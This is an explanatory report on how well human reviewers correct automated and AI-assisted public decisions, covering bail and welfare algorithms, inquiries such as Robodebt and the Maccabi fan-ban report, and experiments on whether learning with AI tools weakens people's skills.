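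Randomisation makes it possible to estimate how the score changes the number of defendants jailed needlessly, even though nobody knows how many of those jailed would have behaved well. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 defendants in each group, the judge releases 700 without the score, of whom 100 get into trouble and 600 do not. With the score, the judge releases 720, of whom 95 get into trouble and 625 do not. Because chance decides who goes into which group, the total number of people who would behave well if released should be about the same in both. The judge releases 25 more of them with the score, so about 25 fewer are jailed needlessly.

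*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used this kind of comparison and found that AI recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate. When the recommendation differed from the judge's decision, it tended to be harsher. Following the recommendations automatically would have made decisions worse, so human discretion seems to have been useful in this court.

The cancellation works only for comparing the judge's decisions with and without the score. An algorithm deciding alone might release people whom the judge would jail with or without the score, and no one knows how they would have behaved if released. Researchers can either calculate a range of possible results or add assumptions. *Triage Score* (2026), which analyses a similar trial in Utah, assumes that the researchers saw all the information the judges had. If so, jailed defendants should resemble released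 ones with the same information. The assumption fails if judges also react to something outside the file, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing.

### Judges whose overrides help

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who often overrode their algorithm's recommendations. It compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, because a judge who prefers to release more people is not necessarily worse at predicting who will misbehave.

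Angelova and colleagues estimated how the algorithm's choices would have turned out by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose, among defendants below a certain risk score, judges who release 80 percent see 10 percent of those people get into trouble, and judges who release 90 percent see 11 percent. Extending a straight line through these invented figures gives an estimate of about 12 percent if everyone in the group went free. The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs. The result depends on extending the trend to release rates higher than most judges', but other ways of extending it gave similar answers.

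Judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm alone. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges could have done better by flipping a coin.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so practice alone did not produce skill here. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious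 violent crime while on release.

These results support limiting some reviewers' discretion more than abolishing it. An agency could ask its best reviewers to handle overrides, but it would first have to identify them. Public pressure is unlikely to help with that. In a later paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in misconduct.

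The results of the Wisconsin trial and the mid-Atlantic study seem to conflict on whether the algorithm or the judge decides better. The two studies covered different courts and used different methods, and the Wisconsin trial involved a single judge. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city varied so much that one good judge in Wisconsin would not be surprising.

### Caseworkers with more than one aim

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to predict how soon a job seeker will find work. The algorithm recommends support programmes for those at highest risk of long-term unemployment, and a caseworker makes the decision. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies the method of Angelova and colleagues to these decisions. The missing outcome here is whether people sent to a programme would have found work without it.

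Only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm at directing support to those most at risk. Caseworkers must record a reason when they depart from a recommendation for a particular programme. But when their reason was that the person would probably find work anyway, their choices were better than random. Rambjer concludes that poor prediction cannot fully explain the overrides and that caseworkers were probably pursuing other goals too.

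The overrides also lowered employment, so on average they did not achieve the legitimate goal of helping those who benefit most from a programme, who may not be those at highest risk. The algorithm tended to recommend programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers corrected this by placing more Swedish-born job seekers in programmes, but employment in that group fell.

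### Poland's low override rate

In 2014 Poland began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A computer scored each person's answers to a questionnaire, and the profile determined what help they could get. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, reports that 2 percent of people received the first profile, 65 percent the second and 33 percent the third. People in the third had less chance of getting help, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up there.

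Clerks at Polish job centres could change the profiling result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* attributes this to lack of time and fear of supervisors. It also cites an official evaluation in which 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted the system changed. Clerks evidently had reasons other than agreement for leaving results unchanged.

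In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska found that the system failed to meet basic methodological standards. The count of overrides was also misleading. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that some clerks worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, if a clerk chooses questionnaire answers that lead to the profile they want, the file will show no override.

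### Why override rates mislead

Algebra makes the same point. In the earlier notation, where a is the AI's accuracy, d the share of errors fixed and f the share of correct outputs spoiled, the override rate for yes-or-no decisions is

(1 − a)d + af

An agency that knows only this total cannot work out the three numbers behind it. The hypothetical offices in the table each review 1,000 files and override ten.

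| Office | AI outputs correct | Errors fixed | Correct outputs spoiled | Files right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 990 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| B | 950 | 10 of 50 | 0 | 960 |
| C | 800 | 2 of 200 | 8 | 794 |

All three offices would report an override rate of 1 percent, even though Office A has an excellent system and an excellent reviewer, while Office C has a poor system and a reviewer who does no better than picking files at random.

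A higher override rate would be no easier to interpret, since the mid-Atlantic judges often overrode their algorithm and most of them made the results worse by doing so.

### Measuring the review itself

An agency can measure d directly by planting errors, like the fictional threats in airport X-rays, because it then knows which files are wrong. The errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, and the agency must remove them before they affect anyone. It also needs to plant enough of them. If a reviewer catches 40 percent of errors in the long run, a test with 50 planted errors could easily give a result anywhere from 26 to 54 percent.

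An agency can measure all three quantities by having a second official independently decide a sample of cases, then examining those where the two officials and the AI do not all agree. This covers real errors, including kinds nobody thought to plant. But if the AI is right 95 percent of the time, a random sample of 200 cases will include only about ten errors, so the agency should combine re-review with planted errors. The second official may also miss the same errors as the first.

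Time per case can show that a review was too quick to be real, since nobody can read a 60-page file in 30 seconds. But a long time may only mean that the reviewer left the file open while away from the desk, and reviewers who know that managers check these times can do this deliberately.

Reversals on appeal come from someone outside the office, who often has new evidence. They mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since few people appeal against a payment they shouldn't have received. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal and 50 win. The office has learned of 50 bad decisions, but the 900 refusals that nobody appealed could contain very few errors or hundreds.

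Recorded reasons also help, as in the Swedish data, because they let researchers tell whether decision-makers were trying to predict better or pursuing a different goal. Together these measures could provide much of the evidence that Green wants agencies to produce. None of them requires new technology, but they do require staff time, which an agency that bought AI to save time may be reluctant to commit.

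### Generative AI in casework

Most of the systems above produce a score or a category, so a reviewer's disagreement is visible. Changes to a drafted ruling are harder to analyse, because a referee may correct a comma, replace a legal argument or reverse the outcome, and a count of edited drafts would treat these alike. To learn from the edits, an agency would have to keep each draft with the final ruling and separate changes of wording from changes of substance.

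Agencies may also let software choose which outputs a person sees. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, tested this by using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into policy topics. Eight reasonable set-ups of the model had nearly the same accuracy, from 68.2 to 70.3 percent. But when Yorke flagged every output with an extracted confidence score below 0.99 for human review, the share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41 percent across the set-ups.

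Agreement between set-ups did not guarantee accuracy either. For 191 questions, all eight gave the same topic, but the human coders had chosen a different one. An office that sent questions to a reviewer only when the set-ups disagreed would have missed all 191.

Yorke's study measured how many outputs would reach a reviewer, but not what reviewers would do with them. Nevada's 90 percent target likewise covers the tool's drafts, but not how well the referees correct them.

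## Inquiries into public decisions that went wrong

Few agencies measure how well their reviewers correct a system's errors, so the public mostly learns about failed review from official inquiries that begin after the harm is done. Investigators can demand emails and question officials under oath, which often lets them establish who saw what. But governments don't hold inquiries into offices whose staff corrected a bad system, so inquiries can show how a check fails but not how often.

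The failures described here follow three patterns. In Australia and Michigan, the government removed the people who used to check decisions. In the Netherlands, officials still reviewed cases but couldn't judge the scores the system gave them. In the most recent cases, people passed on AI-generated text without looking anything up. Only these recent cases involve modern AI. Australia and Michigan relied on fixed rules, and the Netherlands used a scoring model.

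### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, had long checked recipients' declared earnings against tax records, treating a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, a compliance officer used to handle every investigation, and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year.

The Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online system in July 2016. At its height it sent about 20,000 letters a week, far more than officers could have investigated. If recipients did not supply their own figures, the system took their yearly income from the tax office and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, even though benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight.

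Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging their earnings over the year's 26 fortnights gives an income of A$1,000 in each, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. The system then bills them for benefits they were entitled to. An officer with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during the online phase. In effect, the people accused of owing money had to check the debts themselves. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that recipients usually needed old payslips to challenge a debt, and some debts went back to 2010. Many people could not contest their debts.

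As early as December 2016, recipients and whistleblowers were telling journalists about false debts, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background* to a later inquiry. Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, warned the department's most senior official in early 2017. She could recognise a wrong debt but had no authority to stop the scheme. It kept using averaging until November 2019, when the Federal Court declared a debt based on averaging invalid.

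Outside checks also failed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman called the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available" to the department. They were accurate only in that the sums matched the tax data. The Ombudsman's office had examined the calculation, but the fault lay in using yearly data to judge fortnightly income. The office also lacked some evidence because a department had not properly disclosed what it knew about the scheme.

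In his statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese said the scheme affected more than 500,000 people. Ministers had expected it to save billions, but Murray and colleagues report that its failings cost A$565 million. The government has since accepted the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) argues that the resulting reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

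### Michigan's fraud accusations

MIDAS, the Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud, also treated a failure to reply as an admission. When an employer's records did not match a claim, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, the system could automatically rule that they had committed fraud. Many of the questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended.

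Appeals, a federal lawsuit and a state audit revealed the mistakes, and Michigan ended the fully automated findings in 2015. In 2022 the state's supreme court ruled that the victims could seek damages.

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that MIDAS had flagged 53,633 cases between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that the well-known error rate of 93 percent came from a review of only some of them. The state then reviewed about 28,000 more. By May 2017 it had reversed about 47.5 percent of the cases it had reviewed that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The overall error rate was probably between the two figures. Even the lower one, applied to all the flagged cases, would mean about 25,000 false accusations.

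Modern AI makes different kinds of mistakes than these systems did. Robodebt made the same error in every file with uneven earnings, so an investigator could understand thousands of cases by studying one. A language model may get one file right and a nearly identical one wrong, which makes its faults harder to find from a few examples.

The reason for removing the officers is the same, though. Investigating a mismatch takes staff time, and an agency that wants to process many more cases will be tempted to skip it. A benefits office that uses AI to draft rulings could skip investigation by letting each ruling take effect unless the claimant objects. Its officials would then stop investigating cases, and the office might later struggle to find anyone able to restore the check.

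### Dutch risk scores without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

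An official could check the file for mistakes but could not tell whether the model had good grounds for selecting that family. The selection matters because officials often find something wrong when they look closely. Suppose one application in five contains a small mistake, whatever the family's nationality. If officials examine 1,000 applications from foreign parents and 100 from Dutch parents, they will find mistakes in about 200 of the first group and 20 of the second. Even if every finding is correct, the review will seem to confirm that foreign parents are the greater risk.

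The authority read the law so strictly that parents could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

Parents and their lawyers had complained for years before the national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 and journalists began covering the story. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. The Dutch data protection authority had separately found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

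The score was only one cause of the scandal. Many of the worst-affected families came under suspicion because officials were investigating an entire childminding agency, and the repayment rule would have been just as harsh if people had selected every file. Better explanations of the scores would probably have spared some families but not ended the scandal.

A modern drafting tool can give an official a page of reasons instead of just a number, but the reasons or their sources can be made up.

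### A football match that never took place

In October 2025 a safety group run by Birmingham City Council decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. In a report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police referred to a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. A member of the force had got the reference from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot.

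Several people could have caught the error. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of police forces, Cooke (2026) found that some of the report's contents had never gone through the force's intelligence unit. The commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Senior officers approved it, and members of the safety group received it.

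These readers saw an ordinary sentence with a date, two teams and a competition. Checking a list of fixtures would have exposed the error in a minute. But nothing marked the sentence as AI output, and rules on human oversight work only if the reviewer knows there is AI output to oversee. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by British MPs, evidence from the force suggests that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that senior officers did not at first know about it.

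The invented match did not cause the ban, because the group decided on 16 October, eight days before it discussed the report. Other AI output may have contributed. On 9 October the group's chair asked the police for a clearer rationale, and the committee found that some of the questionable claims in their reply came from an AI search. Those claims concerned disorder in Amsterdam in 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax.

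Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the police report and attributes only one, the West Ham match, to Copilot. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200. The police chief later called the 5,000 figure a "professional assumption". The report also accused Maccabi fans of throwing members of the public into the river. The Dutch police knew of one person who ended up in a canal, a Maccabi supporter.

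Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, with officers favouring information that fitted their expectations of the fans. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiments. Copilot's output supported a view the officers already held, so they had little motive to question it. The safety group had less reason to favour that view, but the Home Affairs Committee found that the group had accepted the recommendation on too little evidence and asked for the justification afterwards.

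*The Sunday Times* obtained the report and asked the Dutch police, who did not recognise parts of the account. Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told MPs in December that the West Ham reference came from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Someone at the force had meanwhile told the inspectors about Copilot, and Guildford corrected the record on 12 January 2026. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but criticised a "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

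The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC (2026), announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The watchdog is also examining whether Guildford and senior officers failed to ensure the report was accurate, so the person who ran the searches may not be the only one blamed. It has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

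TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that the same watchdog is investigating a senior detective in Derbyshire who allegedly used Copilot to make decisions in criminal cases. If the allegation is true, the detective used AI in place of the human judgement that the public relies on as a safeguard.

### Deloitte's refunded report

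In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. The review was itself a human check on automated decisions, but Paoli (2025) reported that it contained references to nonexistent academic papers and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte later disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for part of the work.

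Deloitte's staff were supposed to check the text first, and the department, which could also see every footnote, could have checked it before publication. The original list contained 141 sources. At two minutes each, one person could have looked them all up in less than five hours, on a contract worth about A$440,000. In a letter of apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

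Christopher Rudge, a welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found the errors after noticing that the report credited a colleague with a book he didn't recognise, on a subject outside that colleague's field. He contacted a journalist. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the department learned of the problem from the resulting press enquiry and demanded an explanation from Deloitte the same day.

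Rudge's discovery is good evidence that expertise is valuable. Anyone could have found the false references by looking up each one, but Rudge knew the field well enough to become suspicious while reading. A reviewer without that knowledge would have to check every reference to be sure of finding the false ones.

Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 percent of the contract's original value. The department kept the report's findings, and Deloitte said the errors did not affect them. Deloitte may be right, because the findings also rested on an examination of the system. But the invented sources give readers reason to doubt the claims that are harder to check.

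### Invented citations in court orders

Judges have also signed orders that contain false citations. In a Georgia divorce case, a trial judge adopted an order drafted by the husband's lawyer that relied on two nonexistent court decisions. The wife pointed this out on appeal. In June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. The court suspected that the citations came from AI but could not be certain.

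Two US federal judges withdrew faulty rulings the following month and later explained to a senator what had happened. In New Jersey, an intern for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the opinion contained invented quotations and misreported how cases had ended. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order, which named people who had nothing to do with the case. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

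In all three cases the judge could have found the mistakes in a legal database or the case file, but the parties or their lawyers found them first. Litigants who lose have a strong motive to read the order closely, and lawyers can recognise a false citation. Someone who appeals a benefits decision without a lawyer has the same motive but may not know how to look up a case. If Nevada's referees miss a mistake, they therefore can't count on the claimant to find it.

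These failures provide little evidence on whether AI erodes skill. Checking that a source exists takes time and database access but little expertise, and the inquiries did not test what the staff could do without AI. Software could do much of this checking before a person reads the draft.

Known cases probably also give a distorted picture of what goes wrong with generated text. An invented court decision is easy to prove and makes a good news story, but a misreading of a real decision is much harder to expose, because readers have to study the decision and may still disagree about what it means. Misreadings could be far more common than invented sources without ever leading to an inquiry.

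### Checks that worked

People wrongly accused under Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt, and he repeated the ruling in other cases that year. This human check caught the error more than two years before the government stopped averaging incomes.

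Carney had the legal power to set a debt aside, which the compliance officer Colleen Taylor lacked. The tribunal also looked at the evidence afresh, asking whether the department could show what a person had earned in each fortnight. The Ombudsman had asked whether the department's sums matched its data.

But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The department did not challenge Carney's decisions in a higher court, where a judgment would have been public and binding, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme lists the tribunal among the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not". The department kept sending out debts calculated the same way, and most of the people who received them could not have known that a tribunal had already rejected the method.

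## Experiments on students and other learners

Colleen Taylor had done compliance work before Robodebt automated much of it, which probably helped her recognise a wrong debt. Officials hired today may have an AI tool from their first week. Inquiries rarely test whether this makes them worse at spotting mistakes, but researchers have begun to run experiments on the question, mostly with students.

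In most of the experiments, researchers randomly assign learners to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without AI. Most of these tests come straight after practice, so they don't measure what people will remember a month later.

The result also depends on what the comparison group did. Someone who works through exercises with a chatbot may learn less than someone who does them alone, but more than someone who does none.

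### Mathematics at a Turkish high school

The best-known trial compared two AI tutors with ordinary study among nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), and *PNAS* published the results in 2025.

In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to try.

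The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice problems. Control classes had their textbooks and notes. Other classes used "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or "GPT Tutor", which had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The table uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Each AI group's score is the control average plus the estimated effect of its tutor.

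| Group | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the control group. Because scores were low to begin with, that is a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, though the data are consistent with a loss of about 1 to 10 points. GPT Tutor made almost no difference to exam scores, so it avoided the harm but did not teach students more than their textbooks did.

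GPT Base solved mathematics problems correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Students might have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

Bastani and colleagues tested this by comparing problems. Practice scores fell steeply on the problems that GPT Base tended to get wrong, which suggests that students copied its answers. If those answers had also taught them wrong methods, their exam scores should have fallen most on the matching exam problems. The exam scores showed no clear sign of this for logic errors, by far the more common kind, and only a weak sign for arithmetic errors. The researchers conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking that practice requires.

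The trial doesn't prove that giving hints made GPT Tutor safer. Its prompt also contained the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, so it differed from GPT Base in accuracy as well as style. Separating the effects of accuracy and style would require a third chatbot that had the correct solutions and gave them out on request.

Students misjudged the effect. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam performance. Teachers who looked only at practice work would also have been misled, because both tutors narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice but not in the exam.

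### Fractions and reading with a more accurate AI

A chatbot that always has the right answer can also leave people doing worse without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, showed this in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who wrote about medical students.)

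In the first experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a side panel. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the result. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong or skipped answers did not affect their pay. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading passages.

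| Experiment | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable because of how the researchers excluded participants. To leave out anyone who could not do basic fractions, they dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the control group. The remaining control participants were therefore probably better at fractions to begin with than those left in the AI group.

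If everyone the researchers excluded had failed all three final problems, including them would give averages of about 55 percent for the AI group and 54 percent for the control group, and the gap would disappear. That assumption is extreme, but people who fail most of a fractions exercise would probably not do well on the final problems either.

Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in the second experiment by giving everyone a short test before the AI appeared and using it to decide whom to exclude. The two groups then lost similar shares of their participants, about 12 and 13 percent. The control group also got a side panel with worked examples, which disappeared before the final problems, so that both groups had something removed from the screen. The gap shrank to 6 points, or about a fifth of a problem per person. It was still statistically significant, and a similar gap remained among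 participants who had solved every problem on the first test.

The evidence that AI makes people give up is weaker. Skipping is a reasonable measure of persistence because guessing carried no penalty. But in the improved fractions experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The claim therefore depends on the first experiment, which had uneven exclusions, and the reading experiment, which had only 168 participants after exclusions. In the reading experiment, the researchers also counted any answer in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the passages that quickly.

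These adults learned fractions at school, and ten minutes with a chatbot can't have erased that knowledge. The control group had just had more practice that day. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers also change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They didn't test that explanation directly. They also tested people immediately afterwards, so the effect might last for months or disappear within hours.

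### Answers and hints

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants in the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The chat records broadly supported the answers of those who said they had not used it.

| Main use of the AI | Participants | Solved alone at the end | Change since the first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 189 | 65% | down 11 points |
| To get hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | up 5 points |
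| Did not use it | 37 | 89% | up 11 points |
| Control group (no AI available) | 277 | 77% | up 1 point |

The participants chose how to use the AI, and that choice probably reflects how much they cared about the task, so the results don't establish that asking for answers causes harm and asking for hints doesn't. Someone who only wants the fee will ask for answers, then rush or skip the final problems. The groups had similar scores on the first test, but three easy problems are a poor measure of motivation.

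The results for people who ignored the AI show how much this kind of selection can matter. They practised without its help, as the control group did, but solved 89 percent of the final problems, compared with 77 percent for the control group. An unused chatbot is unlikely to have taught them anything about fractions. People who turn down easy help are probably keener or more able than average. The same differences could explain much of the gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers.

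Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives only answers or one that gives only hints, and supplying both chatbots with the same correct solutions. The Turkish trial comes closest to this design, but its two tutors also differed in accuracy.

### Software developers learning a new tool

The most important skill for a reviewer is finding errors in someone else's work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial that included this skill, with 52 software developers, most with at least seven years' experience. Shen did the work in a research programme run by the AI company Anthropic, which employs Tamkin.

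The developers had to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

Developers who had used the AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a difference of 17 percent, or two grade points. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes working out what to ask the AI. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time.

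The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI probably did better on these because they had more practice, typically running into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. They also met more errors caused by misunderstanding Trio itself and had to work out what had gone wrong. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare question types, and the sample is small, so the result needs repeating. It is still the most direct evidence in these trials that learning with AI can weaken the skill needed to check AI.

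Screen recordings showed that the developers used the assistant in very different ways.

| How they used the AI | Developers | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
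| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

The two developers with the highest average had let the AI write the code, so accepting a complete answer may do little harm to someone who then studies it. A trainee referee could similarly ask why a draft cites one rule and not another. But two people are too few to establish this, and the developers again chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have done so because they were already confused.

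Experiments like these also depend on the control group not using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, on a different recruitment platform, 35 percent of people in the no-AI group used it anyway. Around a quarter did so in a second pilot, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then changed platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking participants not to use other tools, so some of the "unassisted" scores in their study may reflect outside help.

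### Memory after six weeks

One trial left a much longer gap before the final test. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to study artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or with traditional methods only, then gave them a surprise test 45 days later. According to ScienceAlert, the ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10, compared with 6.85 for the other group.

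The long gap makes this better evidence about lasting knowledge than a test at the end of a lesson, and students couldn't revise because the test was a surprise. The study doesn't show which part of using ChatGPT caused the difference. Students might have remembered less because the chatbot wrote their answers, or because they finished sooner and spent less time on the subject. If time was the reason, a teacher could fix part of the problem by setting more work.

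### Brain activity while writing

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted far more attention than its evidence justifies. According to the news article *Your brain and ChatGPT*, 54 people wrote essays over four sessions while an EEG headset recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, another searched the web without AI, and a third used no outside help. The researchers warned that people who rely on the chatbot accumulate "cognitive debt", a lack of mental engagement that affects memory and creativity.

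Each group had only 18 people. Klement, in a newsletter also called *Your brain on ChatGPT*, calls this a significant weakness that could lead to wrong results, and Liu and colleagues list the study among those limited by small samples. A comparison of two groups of 18 can reliably detect only very large differences. EEG also produces many measurements for each person, which makes it more likely that an apparent pattern will arise by chance.

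Even much lower brain activity during a task would not show that people had lost an ability, because the tool may just be doing some of the work, as a calculator does.

### Physics at Harvard

Other trials found that learners gained from AI. In autumn 2023, Gregory Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and colleagues compared an AI tutor with their own classes, publishing the results in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. Fewer than 200 undergraduates took part, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*. One week, half of the students learned a topic in class while the rest learned it from the tutor in their rooms. The two groups swapped the next week.

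Students scored an average of 4.4 on a short test after using the AI tutor and 3.6 after the class, the Harvard Gazette (2024) reported. They started with the same knowledge in both cases, and the researchers calculated that they learned more than twice as much with the AI. The class was a demanding comparison because Kestin's students work on problems together and get feedback as they go, instead of listening to traditional lectures.

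The tutor had the correct solutions and the feedback that Kestin planned to give in class. It revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try each step first. Staff supervised the sessions over Zoom, so the trial can't show whether students would use the tutor properly on their own. The trial covered only two lessons and tested students straight after each one. Students could go at their own pace with the tutor, which may have helped them even without AI.

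Kestin sees the tutor mainly as a way to introduce topics before class, and he does not want it to replace classes. When KQED published its article, he was also trying it as a homework assistant and saw promising signs for basic problems but not for advanced ones.

### After-school English in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial was larger and took place in much harder conditions. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, studied a programme at nine public secondary schools in Benin City in June and July 2024. Students, typically aged about 15, attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. They worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers supplied the first prompt, which set the chatbot up as a tutor, and walked round to keep students on task. The internet and power supply often failed.

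Students invited to the programme scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English on a pencil-and-paper test afterwards than students who had lost the lottery for places. That difference would move an average student to about the 59th percentile. Invited students also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered far more than the sessions had. This result is reassuring because the researchers did not write that exam.

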